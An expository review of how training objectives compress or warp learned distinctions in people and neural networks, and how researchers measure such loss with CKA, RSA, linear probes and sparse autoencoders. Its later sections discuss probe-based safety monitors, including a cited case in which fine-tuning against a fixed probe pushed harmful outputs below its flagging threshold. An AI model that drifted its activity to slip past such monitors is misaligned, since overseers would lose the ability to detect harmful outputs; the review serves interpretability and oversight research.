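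An experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) shows that even experts can miss a large, unexpected object when they are searching for something else. The researchers asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans of lungs for nodules, small growths that may be cancer. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, about 48 times the size of an average nodule, in the last scan. Twenty of the 24 (83%) did not report it. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked directly at its location. When the researchers later showed them the image and asked whether they noticed anything unusual, all 24 saw the gorilla.

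The radiologists' result shows an effect of the task they were doing at the time, and not only of their training. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* notes that people with no medical training did the same search and none of them saw the gorilla. If anything, training helped the radiologists slightly.

A gorilla is also an odd test, since radiologists don't need to find one. Williams and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, tested whether radiologists would notice something they should report. Fifty radiologists searched scans for lung nodules, and 66% missed a 9.1-centimetre breast tumour in the final scan. When the researchers asked 30 radiologists to look for a broader range of abnormalities, only 3% missed it, so changing the instructions removed nearly all of the failure without any retraining. More experienced radiologists were no less likely to miss the tumour.

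Expertise sometimes makes people miss more. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports an experiment in which professional fingerprint analysts and novices compared prints, one of which contained a hidden gorilla. The analysts were more likely than the novices to miss a large gorilla, probably because they were better at filtering out whatever did not help them match the prints. But when people count passes in a basketball game, skilled players are more likely than novices to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through it. This may be because their skill makes the counting easier and leaves them attention to spare.

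### Japanese speakers and English /r/ and /l/

All of these failures developed within an hour or disappeared with a new instruction. Learning a first language takes years, and its effects are much harder to undo. Japanese does not distinguish /r/ from /l/, and many Japanese adults struggle to hear the difference between "rock" and "lock" even after long study of English.

Japanese speakers are not born with difficulty telling the English r and l apart. Kuhl and colleagues (2006) found that Japanese and American infants aged six to eight months distinguished the two sounds about equally well, with around 64% correct. By ten to twelve months, the Americans improved to about 74%, while the Japanese infants fell to about 60%. Most of the gap came from improvement in the American infants, who needed the distinction for English.

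Iverson and colleagues (2003) studied which acoustic differences adults hear in English /r/ and /l/. A speech sound concentrates its energy in several bands of frequency, called formants, and English /r/ and /l/ differ mainly in the third. The researchers made synthetic syllables that varied in the second and third formants and asked listeners to judge how similar they sounded. Japanese adults were most sensitive to the second formant, which is irrelevant to the English distinction. German adults, whose own language has both an /r/ and an /l/, were more sensitive to the cues that separate the English sounds. Iverson and colleagues concluded that early experience changes fairly basic auditory processing, which interferes with learning new sound categories later. A Japanese listener who attends to the second formant will hear plenty of variation among English /r/ and /l/ sounds, but that variation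 won't help to tell the two apart.

Other theories attribute the problem to the sound categories of a listener's native language. *High variability phonetic training in adaptive adverse conditions* explains that, under the Perceptual Assimilation Model, listeners fit foreign sounds into these categories, so two foreign sounds may end up in the same one. Under the Native Language Magnet theory, sounds near a native category seem more alike than they physically are.

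In an older experiment, Miyawaki and colleagues (1975) played Japanese and American listeners a series of syllables running from /ra/ to /la/, and the Japanese listeners had trouble telling them apart. When the researchers played only the third formant, which doesn't sound like speech on its own, the Japanese listeners told the steps apart as accurately as the Americans did. They could still hear the physical difference, and had trouble only when it was part of a speech sound.

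Training can recover some of the contrast. In an early attempt, Strange and Dittmann had Japanese speakers practice judging whether sounds from a synthetic series running from "rock" to "lock" were the same or different, and gave them feedback. *High or low?*, which reviews this work, reports that they improved on that series and on a new synthetic one from "rake" to "lake", but that the improvement did not carry over to natural recordings of words.

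Logan, Lively and Pisoni (1991) instead used natural words recorded by six speakers, with /r/ and /l/ in many positions. *The effects of high versus low talker variability and individual aptitude* reports that the learners' improvement carried over to new words and new speakers, but the gains were small and only six listeners took part. In a follow-up with Japanese speakers who knew little English, Lively and colleagues (1994) found that accuracy fell by only 2 percentage points in the three months after training ended. After six months, it was still 4.5 points above its level before training, even though the listeners had been living among Japanese speakers.

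It is less certain that the variety of speakers caused the improvement. *The effects of high versus low talker variability and individual aptitude* directly compared training with several speakers to training with one, in English speakers learning Mandarin tones. Both groups improved with unfamiliar voices. *High or low?* likewise found no clear advantage for several speakers when Greek speakers learned an English vowel contrast. Both studies still support the earlier finding that adults can learn to hear distinctions their first language does not use.

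### Which kind of loss is it?

Of the three outcomes, the human evidence looks most like a distinction that people keep but don't use. The radiologists saw the gorilla once someone asked about it, and Yim and Sloutsky's learners soon found the newly relevant shape. Even the Japanese listeners, who had ignored a difference all their lives, could hear it in sounds other than speech.

Speech perception also shows signs of compression. Japanese listeners discriminate /r/ and /l/ syllables poorly even when told to listen for a difference, and weeks of practice produce only modest gains. Some stage of processing between the ear and the judgement has made the difference smaller or harder to access. The memory gap that Vance and colleagues found comes closest to erasure, but it affects what people know about past items, not what they can perceive in new ones.

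People can notice again what they learned to ignore, partly because it is still in front of them. A radiologist trained to search for nodules can look at the scan again, and the training has not changed the scan or the radiologist's eye. Fine-tuning can change how a network represents its input as well as how it uses that representation, so the original distinction may no longer exist intact anywhere in the network.

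## Why would training on an objective warp a network's representation?

*Categorical Perception and the Evolution of Supervised Learning in Neural Nets* (Harnad, Hanson and Lubin, 1991) describes training that moved networks' representations, in simulations far smaller than any language model. The researchers trained each network on eight lines of different lengths. In the first stage, the network only had to reproduce the line it received. In the second, it also had to give the four shorter lines one name and the four longer lines another. Before and after the second stage, the researchers measured the distances between the lines' representations in the network's hidden units, which lie between its input and its output.

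Learning the names pulled lines with the same name together, pushed lines with different names apart, or did both. This happened with all six encodings of the lines. It persisted in networks with twelve hidden units for eight inputs, so a shortage of hidden units could not explain it. The effect was already present, though smaller, when training stopped as soon as the network could separate the two groups, and further training increased it beyond what the task seemed to need. The effect was much weaker, and absent for some encodings, when the researchers compared separate networks instead of the same network at two stages.

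Harnad and colleagues attribute the warping to limited space. Each hidden unit's activity lies between 0 and 1, and learning to reproduce the lines spreads their representations towards the edges of that space. To separate the two groups, the network then has to move some of these representations closer together. Because it still has to reproduce every line, training could compress the differences within a group but not erase them.

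These simulations don't show whether networks need the warping. *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model* (Thériault, Perez-Gay and colleagues, 2018) says it is still unclear whether warping is essential to categorisation or a by-product of it. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal argue that efficient learning requires warping.

### From the loss to the best code

Their argument starts from cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. If a network gives the correct category a probability q, its loss on that example is −ln q. A network that gives the correct category 90% has a loss of 0.105, and one that gives it 50% has a loss of 0.693. Some inputs are truly ambiguous, so even a perfect network has some average loss. Anything above that minimum splits exactly into two parts:

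excess loss = [I(category; input) − I(category; activity)] + decoding error

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The bracketed term is the information about the category that is in the input but missing from the activity of the last hidden layer. The decoding error is the gap between the network's output probabilities and the best ones calculable from that activity. Because the input is fixed, training can reduce the bracketed term only by making the activity carry more information about the category. The formula has no term for information about anything else.

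The next step concerns how the activity should represent the input. Suppose that inputs vary along a single feature x, and that a large number of slightly noisy units represent it. Then, approximately:

I(category; activity) = I(category; x) − ½ ∫ [F_cat(x) / F_code(x)] p(x) dx

The function p(x) gives how common each value of x is. The two F terms are Fisher information, which measures how sharply a response changes when the input changes slightly. F_cat measures this for the category probabilities, and F_code measures it for the network's activity, relative to the noise. F_code is closely related to d′, the sensitivity measure from the human experiments. If a system uses its activity efficiently, it can tell apart two inputs a small step δx apart with d′ = δx√F_code.

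The integral is the information lost to noise. The loss is greatest where the category changes quickly with x but the activity changes slowly. With no limit on its total sensitivity, a network would do best to increase F_code everywhere. With a limit, it does best to concentrate its sensitivity where F_cat is high. The best F_code is proportional to F_cat if the limit is on how much information the activity carries about x, and to the square root of F_cat if the limit is on the average of F_code.

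### A worked example

Suppose there are two categories, and the probability of the first is P = σ(kx), where σ is the S-shaped curve from the formula for raters' preferences and k sets how abruptly one category gives way to the other. The boundary is at x = 0, where P is one half. For two categories, F_cat is the square of the slope of P divided by P(1 − P). The slope of this curve is kP(1 − P), so:

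F_cat = k²P(1 − P)

The table shows how F_cat falls with distance from the boundary. The last two columns give the d′ of the best code for a small step of fixed size, as a share of its value at the boundary.

| kx | P | F_cat | Relative d′ if F_code follows F_cat | Relative d′ if F_code follows √F_cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250k² | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197k² | 0.89 | 0.94 |
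| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105k² | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045k² | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007k² | 0.16 | 0.40 |

At kx = 3, F_cat is about 5.5 times smaller than at the boundary. The best code is therefore about 2.4 times less sensitive there under the first limit and 1.5 times less sensitive under the second. The code compresses differences well inside a category, but F_cat never reaches zero along this dimension, so the theory doesn't predict that those differences disappear.

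If a second feature has no bearing on the category, P doesn't change along it, so F_cat is exactly zero in that direction. In a space with many dimensions, F_cat is above zero along only one direction at each point when there are two categories, and along at most M − 1 when there are M. A training signal that only sorts inputs into good and bad is therefore insensitive to nearly every direction in which they could differ.

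But where F_cat is zero, the integral is the same whether or not the network is sensitive to the second feature, so the objective alone creates no pressure to drop it. Training favors dropping the feature only if keeping it uses up sensitivity that would be more useful elsewhere. If learning adds sensitivity near the boundary without taking it from anywhere else, nothing has to shrink. That would fit the human experiments, which support stretching much better than shrinking.

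### What the theory assumes

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal describe the best possible code, and a real network may fall well short of it. They assume that the network learns from the full distribution of the data, whereas real training uses a finite set of examples. The approximate formula requires smooth probabilities, a little noise in the units, and many more units than relevant features. Without noise, a perfect reader could detect even the smallest difference in activity, so stretching the boundary would not help. Networks often have noise during training, for example from dropout, which randomly switches units off, but they usually have none when people use them.

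The formula also divides by F_code, so it applies only to directions in which the network has some sensitivity. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal therefore use simulations to show what happens in the other directions. When they trained a small network on three overlapping categories in a plane, its sensitivity in the less useful direction fell steadily relative to the more useful one, except where all three categories met.

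They also trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it a series of 31 images that gradually turned a 4 into a 9. After training, F_code was highest near the point where the network switched from one answer to the other. *Categorical Perception: A Groundwork for Deep Learning* (2020) reports their earlier simulations, in which the warping was stronger in deeper layers. The theory is harder to test on real tasks because researchers seldom know the true probability of each category. *Information theoretic study of the neural geometry induced by category learning* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2023), a short version of the work, lists estimating F_cat among the open problems.

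Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, found similar warping without using noise, by calculating how much a network magnifies each small region of its input space. In very wide networks with random weights, magnification depends only on the size of the input. After training on points separated by a wavy line, small networks magnified the area along the line. A 34-layer image classifier did the same between pictures of different kinds of object, and the contrast increased with depth. It also magnified areas near boundaries that it had put in the wrong place.

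This finding is limited evidence about ignored distinctions. Magnification combines the stretching in all directions, so a tenfold stretch in one direction and a tenfold contraction in another would cancel out. High magnification near a boundary therefore doesn't show that any particular difference has shrunk. The same pattern appeared in a network trained on images without labels, although not in one trained by a different label-free method, so a fine-tuned model's representation may have been warped before fine-tuning began. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues also caution that they examined only simple tasks and thin slices through the space of possible images.

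### Two cases of brief fine-tuning

The theory describes where training should end, but fine-tuning may stop long before that. Its effect on a distinction along the way depends on the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss.

In case A, the network represents a difference that doesn't affect its output on the new task. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to sort customers' messages by product, and the model also represents whether a customer is joking. If this doesn't affect the sorting, representing it slightly more or less strongly doesn't change the loss, so minimizing the loss doesn't systematically strengthen or weaken the representation.

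Only weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, would then reduce the difference. In its common form, it multiplies each weight by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the decay setting. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.01, each step removes one ten-millionth of the weight. After 1,000 steps the weight has lost about 0.01% of its value, and halving it would take nearly 7 million steps. Brief fine-tuning therefore leaves the distinction almost unchanged in case A.

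In case B, the difference does affect the output, but the training data give both situations the same target. For example, a model might answer a programmer who asks how to kill a process but refuse to help someone kill a person. If the new training examples contain refusals to both requests, the difference in the model's outputs adds to the loss, so training actively removes it.

The two-unit network from the earlier example shows how. Let true claims lie at height h and false ones at height −h, and let the readout multiply the height by a weight w. If m is the part of the score that depends on how convincing a claim is, a true claim scores m + wh and an equally convincing false one scores m − wh. Suppose that training now demands the same score, T, for both. Half the sum of the squared errors is then:

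loss = (m − T)² + (wh)²

The first term sets the overall level of the scores, and the second directly penalizes the distinction. Training reduces that penalty by lowering both w and h, but at different speeds. Lowering w makes the readout less sensitive to the distinction, while lowering h brings the representations closer together. If the steps are very small, h² − w² stays constant.

In the original network, h was 2 and w was 1, so h² − w² is 3. Training ends with w at zero and h at √3, or about 1.73. The gap between true and false claims has shrunk by only 13%, but the scores no longer depend on it. If the network had started with h = 1 and w = 2, its scores would have been the same, since wh would still be 2. But the same training would have moved h towards zero and w to 1.73, nearly erasing the distinction.

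Two networks can therefore behave identically before and after the same fine-tuning, while one keeps a distinction and the other loses it. In this example, the outcome depends on whether the representation or the readout is larger to begin with. If the readout reaches zero first, case B turns into case A and the pressure on the representation stops. In a deep network, the merging can happen at the readout or any earlier layer. Classifiers trained for very long can end in neural collapse, where nearly all variation within each category disappears from the last layer.

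Case A is also idealised, because real networks don't store each distinction in its own weights. A training step that strengthens one feature also changes every other feature that depends on the same weights, unless the features use unrelated patterns of activity. These side effects could enlarge an ignored difference as easily as shrink it. However, many networks rescale each layer's activity to a standard size, so if one difference grows, the others may become smaller in comparison.

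*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that fine-tuning can teach a simple two-layer network a feature it didn't learn in pretraining while leaving its pretrained features intact. The number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the size of the input. So a network doesn't have to give up what it already represents to learn something new, though the proof covers only networks much simpler than language models.

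### Rich and lazy learning

Training can change mainly a neural network's readout or mainly its representation, and theorists call the two extremes lazy and rich learning. In lazy learning, the network mostly reweights features it already has. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) defines the lazy extreme by a vanishingly small change in the hidden representations. In rich learning, the network reshapes its features to suit the task. Only a network with at least some rich learning could reach the representations that the theory of efficient codes describes.

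In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) produced both lazy and rich learning on the same task by varying only the size of the random initial weights. The networks were given images of a blob and had to judge its horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other. Large initial weights led to lazy learning, in which the hidden units kept both positions in both contexts. Small initial weights led to rich learning, in which the hidden units compressed whichever position was irrelevant in the current context.

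The lazy networks learned up to ten times faster, but the rich networks coped better with noise in the images and needed only three dimensions of hidden activity to perform at their best, compared with eight for the lazy ones. Compressing irrelevant information can therefore make a network more reliable at its task, which gives developers no reason to notice the compression or object to it. Flesch and colleagues also found that a penalty on large weights could turn a lazy network into a rich one. This penalty acts much like weight decay, so decay that has little effect over 1,000 small steps may have a large effect in longer training.

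The rich networks compressed each position in one context but kept it in the other, because training included both contexts and each needed a different position. If training had covered only one context, the loss would not have required the network to keep the second position. The mix of training tasks therefore matters as much to overseers as any single task.

These networks started from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from trained ones. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to training in two stages. In a simplified network that can be solved mathematically, the outcome depends on the overall size of the initial weights and on how that size is divided between layers. If pretraining leaves a large representation in the first layer, fine-tuning tends to reuse its features with little change,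 much as the larger h survived in the two-unit network. The paper also proves a trade-off, in which a network can't both rely fully on its pretrained features and be fully free to reshape them.

A network can also learn in a way that falls between these extremes, both reusing and refining its old features. In the simplified network, this works best when the new task needs only some of the features from pretraining. Anguita and colleagues looked for signs of it in an image classifier pretrained on 98 kinds of image and fine-tuned on two others. When they set the weights to encourage richer learning, fine-tuning reduced the number of dimensions in the last layer's activity, and the remaining dimensions largely overlapped with those the pretrained network already used. Fine-tuning can therefore compress a pretrained network's representation. But the researchers had chosen the weights to bring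 this about, and telling two kinds of image apart is a much narrower task than answering questions.

None of these studies establishes how rich fine-tuning is in large language models. A low learning rate and few training steps make lazy learning more likely, while long reinforcement learning leaves more room for rich learning.

### How people differ from pretrained networks

The same warping may have different causes in people and networks. In *A neural network model of how category learning alters perceptual similarity*, Rosedahl, Serre and Watanabe (2024) propose that category learning changes human perception by directing attention, which strengthens or weakens the response of some visual neurons. If so, categories that people can learn by attending to one feature should change perception more than categories that require them to combine several. Same-different tests with 20 people matched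 this prediction. Fine-tuning, by contrast, alters weights that the network then uses for every input. A new prompt may still change which features a network uses, as the change of context did for Flesch and colleagues' networks, but it can't restore a feature that the weights no longer compute.

Human learning also seems to change the early stages of perception very little. Flesch and colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged pictures of trees by leaf density in one context and branch density in the other. A decoder could read a feature from activity in early visual areas whether or not that feature was relevant to the current judgment. In the frontal and parietal areas they examined, it could do so reliably only when the feature was relevant. Fine-tuning can change even a network's earliest layers, but developers can keep an exact copy from before fine-tuning and compare the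 two, which nobody can do with a person.

The number of categories also differs. Participants in the human experiments usually learned two, so in the theory only one direction matters at each point. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so supervised fine-tuning on varied answers can make many directions matter. Training it to give the same refusal to many different requests is much closer to the participants' task.

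People also keep using the distinctions that an experiment ignores. Someone who spends an hour sorting squares by brightness still judges sizes in daily life. A model fine-tuned on narrow data gets no such practice unless its developers mix in other data or keep its behaviour close to what it was before.

People also differ in how they learn. *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* divides participants into "lumpers", whose learning resembled that of rich networks, and "splitters", whose learning was more like that of lazy ones. An average over both groups may describe neither, so we can't use the human results to predict which kind of learner a given model will resemble. To find out, researchers have to measure the model's own activity, which they can record in full and without the noise of a brain scan.

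## How can a lost distinction be measured?

Several common measures of a network's recorded activity describe the representation as a whole. They can show that fine-tuning changed something, but not whether a particular distinction survived. To learn whether a model still separates true claims from convincing false ones, researchers have to collect examples of both and test whether the recorded activity distinguishes them.

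### Effective rank

Effective rank counts how many directions a set of representations spreads over, weighted by how much they vary along each. The calculation starts by finding the representation's principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the points vary along them. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance along direction i, then:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

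Equal variance along three directions gives a rank of 3, and variance along only one gives a rank of 1. The formula does not depend on what the directions mean. Suppose two networks represent claims along three directions: truth, topic and tone. In network A, true claims lie at 2 and false ones at −2 along the truth direction, which gives a variance of 4. In network B, true claims start at 1 and false ones at −1.

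| Network | Variance along truth, topic, tone | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| A before fine-tuning | 4, 4, 4 | 3.00 |
| A after | 4, 1, 1 | 2.38 |
| B before fine-tuning | 1, 10, 1 | 1.76 |
| B after | 0, 6, 6 | 2.00 |

Network A's rank falls although the gap between true and false claims is unchanged, and Network B's rank rises although the gap has disappeared.

A single direction with little variance barely affects effective rank, but such directions can hold information a model needs for a task. Li and colleagues deleted the ten directions of greatest variance from the last-layer representation of the language model OLMo-2 7B. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 15.5%.

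### Cosine similarity and CKA

Another approach is to compare a model's representations of the same text before and after fine-tuning. If these are the lists of numbers h and h′, their cosine similarity is h·h′ / (|h| |h′|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

The cosine similarity between a model's representations before and after fine-tuning can stay high even when a distinction is lost, because all inputs may share a large component that fine-tuning leaves unchanged. Suppose every claim has the value 10 along one direction, while true and false claims have the values 1 and −1 along a second, perpendicular direction. If fine-tuning moves both groups to 0 along the second direction, the distinction is gone, but the cosine between each claim's old and new representations is still 0.995. Language models have a few coordinates with very large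 values. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) compared one direction in a base model with the matching direction in a model trained from it. Because of those few coordinates, the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the prompts used. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation made the comparison stable.

Cosine similarity can also give a false alarm. Rotating every representation by 90 degrees in the same plane can bring the cosine down to 0 without changing the distance between any two of them. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which avoids this by comparing how similar each pair of examples is in one representation and in the other. Let X and Y hold the two representations, with one row per example,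 one column per unit, and each column's average subtracted. Linear CKA is then:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating a representation or scaling it uniformly does not change CKA.

Stretching or shrinking a single direction changes CKA, but the size of the change depends heavily on that direction's variance. If fine-tuning only changes the variances along fixed directions from aᵢ to bᵢ, CKA equals Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² Σbᵢ²). If the topic direction has a variance of 10 and the truth direction has a variance of 1, erasing only the truth direction lowers CKA from 1 to 0.995. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves more generally that a component's effect on CKA grows with the square of its variance.

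Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested how much loss CKA can miss in BERT, an early language model. They deleted principal components from its last layer, smallest first, until CKA showed a bigger difference between the original and reduced layers than between two copies of BERT trained from different random starts. By then, they had deleted 97% of the components, and a probe's accuracy at telling positive from negative film reviews had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Orthogonal Procrustes distance, an older measure that rotates one representation to fit the other and adds up the remaining differences, detected the damage sooner, when about 85% of the components were gone and accuracy was 70%.

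CKA can just as easily exaggerate a change. In a synthetic test in *Geometric Stability* (2026), removing only the largest component cut CKA from 1 to 0.273. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes work in which researchers set the CKA between layers to values of their choice while the networks' behaviour hardly changed. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that with many units and few examples, standard CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random data. Language model tests normally involve a few hundred prompts and several thousand units, so researchers should use the corrected version.

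### Variance within and between groups

Labelling examples by group makes it possible to measure a particular distinction. The simplest labelled measure divides the variance within groups by the variance between them. Within-group variance is the average squared distance of examples from their own group's mean, and between-group variance is the average squared distance of the group means from the overall mean.

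For the six claims in the earlier two-unit example, the ratio is 0.17 before fine-tuning and 17 after compression. After erasure it has no finite value, because the group means coincide. The ratio of 17 overstates the loss, because all the variance within groups lay along the other axis and a reader could still separate the claims perfectly. Measuring only along the direction that separates the groups avoids this problem and gives d′, the gap between the means divided by the spread. Neither measure detects a difference between groups that have the same mean but different shapes.

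The choice of labels also matters. When a model is trained to sort messages by product and the variance within each product shrinks, the ratio doesn't show which differences between messages about the same product have shrunk. To find out whether the model still represents joking, researchers have to recalculate the ratio with joking and serious messages as the groups.

### Distances compared with a predicted pattern

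Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses all the pairwise distances between items. Researchers list the distances that a hypothesis predicts, measure the actual distances, and calculate the rank correlation between the two lists. RSA can detect warping at a category boundary, which a comparison of two group means cannot.

In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Jon-Paul Cacioli used RSA to test for categorical perception of numbers in six language models. The models processed sentences containing the numbers 4 to 20, and two hypotheses competed to predict the distances between them:

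continuous: |ln x − ln y|

with a boundary: |ln x − ln y| + 1 if x and y have different numbers of digits

The first formula gives a distance of 0.118 between 8 and 9 and 0.105 between 9 and 10. The second, which expresses the boundary hypothesis, gives the same distance between 8 and 9 but 1.105 between 9 and 10. The second formula fitted better at every layer in the main range of the analysis, in all six models. In a separate regression, whether a pair crossed the boundary explained 5% to 27% of the variance in distances beyond what numerical distance explained.

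The study's controls make it a good model for others. The table gives the correlation for the boundary hypothesis minus the correlation for the continuous one, so a positive number means the boundary improves the fit.

| Condition | Range across the six models |
|---|---|
| Digit boundary at 10 | +0.023 to +0.087 |
| Digit boundary at 100 | +0.162 to +0.476 |
| Pretend boundary at 15 | negative in all six |
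| Pretend boundary at 150 | +0.012 to +0.042 |
| Temperatures, boundary between cold and hot | −0.069 to −0.009 |
| Made-up words in no stated order | −0.023 to +0.004 |
| Made-up words in a stated order | +0.004 to +0.017 |

The warping is therefore not a general unevenness in how models represent numbers. The control at 150 is less clear than the one at 15, perhaps because it picks up some of the effect at 100. The temperature result is also limited, because people disagree about where cold ends and hot begins. A category with a clearer boundary might have produced warping.

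Most of the models split 10 into more tokens than 9, but the two Llama models use one token for each and still showed the effect, so token count can't fully explain it. Only two of the five instruction-tuned models, Gemma and Qwen, could reliably sort the numbers by digit count when asked. Cacioli concludes that the input's format is enough to produce warping, without explicit knowledge of the category. Pretraining may still have contributed, because text uses one-digit and two-digit numbers differently.

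The comparison most relevant to fine-tuning is between two versions of Llama 3 8B. The boundary's advantage was 0.032 in the base model and 0.023 in the instruction-tuned one. Researchers who measured a model only after fine-tuning could therefore mistakenly attribute warping to the training when it was already in the base model. One pair of models can't show that instruction tuning never warps anything, especially since this tuning wasn't designed to teach digit counts.

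RSA has its own weakness, because every feature that affects the distances also affects the correlation. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that unequal scaling and duplicated features change the score even when two networks compute the same function. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's substitute for Fisher information is the cosine distance between the network's activity for neighbouring inputs, which takes less computation. It also measures local stretching without showing whether the network uses it.

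### Two tests with probes

A linear probe gives each input a score, w·x + b, where x is the representation at one layer and the weights w and offset b come from labelled examples. Researchers often summarise its success by the AUC, the chance that a random harmful request, say, scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. If each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, the AUC converts directly to d′:

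AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Converting AUC to d′ helps reveal compression because, when a probe works well, AUC barely changes as the separation shrinks. For example, a fall in AUC from 0.999 to 0.99 means that d′ has fallen from 4.37 to 3.29, a loss of about a quarter of the separation.

Researchers can retrain a probe on the fine-tuned model's activity to test whether the information is still present. They can also apply the old probe unchanged, which tests whether the information is still where that probe was trained to detect it. The second test matters to any company that wants to use a monitor built for one version of a model on the next.

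Tsatsos ran both tests on four base models and two successors of each, one instruction-tuned and one trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. The probes learned to detect harmful requests using XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmless requests contain alarming words. In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. But probes trained on the base models, where their AUC was between 0.878 and 0.931, changed in AUC by only −0.011 to +0.027 when applied to the successors. Retrained probes did slightly better, so the successors had kept the information, mostly in the same place.

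If rotation by an angle θ were the only thing that reduced a probe's separation, and both groups were spread equally in every direction, the old probe would keep cos θ of the available d′, or 87% for 30 degrees. On the models trained on reasoning, the old probes kept 88% to 98%, more than cos θ for their angles. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probe's score. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts in those models. A large angle is therefore not evidence that training targeted a distinction, or that a monitor has stopped working.

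*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that as small models continued training, probes fitted to them earlier fell nearly to chance within 1,500 steps. A linear map from the new activity to the old, fitted without labels, restored the probes' performance in all nine cases, so the information was still there. In another experiment, the training objective pulled each representation towards a reconstruction made from a text description of it. Even retrained probes then lost accuracy, although the model predicted text as well as before. An overseer who checked only the old probes or only the quality of the text could not have told these cases apart.

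A probe's threshold can fail even when its direction still separates harmful outputs from harmless ones. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes fine-tuning that penalised a model whenever a fixed probe flagged its output. The scores of harmful and harmless outputs both drifted down until the harmful ones fell below the threshold, although a new probe could still have separated the two groups. Such a shift would not change the AUC, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves their order unchanged.

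A probe can also score well by detecting alarming wording instead of actual harm. On XSTest, Tsatsos's probes easily beat a text-only classifier, which scored 0.728. On a second set of prompts, from different authors, the text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes between 0.669 and 0.840. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they were partly detecting wording. If fine-tuning erased the distinction between harmful and merely harmful-sounding requests, such a probe might keep most of its AUC.

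A linear probe can also overfit. If it has more inputs than training examples, it can usually fit any labels, including random ones, so only its performance on new examples is informative. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a sensible procedure for a probe that separates true statements from false ones. The researchers trained it on four datasets, discarded layers where it fitted poorly, and checked that it generalised before applying it unchanged to fine-tuned models.

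### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a representation as a short list of active features from a large dictionary, and people can often interpret these features. In principle, researchers could use them to find which distinctions fine-tuning has changed without guessing the distinctions first.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) used a dictionary of 262,144 features to examine Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model that had already been instruction-tuned. Chopra fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each of four further tasks, using 2,000 examples for three of them and 50 for the fourth. The table gives the cosine similarity between each copy and the original at the end of training, for the raw activity and for the features.

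| Training data | Activity, layer 7 | Activity, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical relations between sentences | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Math problems | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calls to software tools | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

Chopra takes the gap between the two measures as evidence that meaning changed a lot even though activity stayed stable. The gap does show that a cosine of 0.96 doesn't prove that little has changed. But the lower figures may overstate the change, for three reasons.

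The dictionary sets any feature below a threshold to zero. Suppose the threshold is 1, and fine-tuning moves two features from 1.05 and 0.95 to 0.95 and 1.05. Before thresholding, the original and fine-tuned features have a cosine similarity of 0.995. After thresholding, the cosine similarity is 0 because they have no active feature in common.

The dictionary also subtracts a fixed offset before it calculates the features, which can greatly change the cosine similarity between two representations. If a representation moves from (10, 1) to (10, −1), the cosine similarity between the old and new versions is 0.98, but it drops to −1 after subtracting 10 from the first coordinate of each.

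Finally, the dictionary was made for the original model and may describe a changed one badly. In an extreme case from *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a dictionary fitted to a small model's final readout weights failed on versions of the model from early in training. Dictionaries usually work better after fine-tuning. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) found that dictionaries trained on six base models reconstructed the chat versions' activity only 7% to 8% worse, and most of that loss came from the switch to chat text rather than the change of model. Yet where the two versions' activity differed most, they shared only 10% to 50% of their active features. The old dictionary could still describe the new activity, but with different features. Low feature similarity can therefore mean that a model has rearranged its information without losing any.

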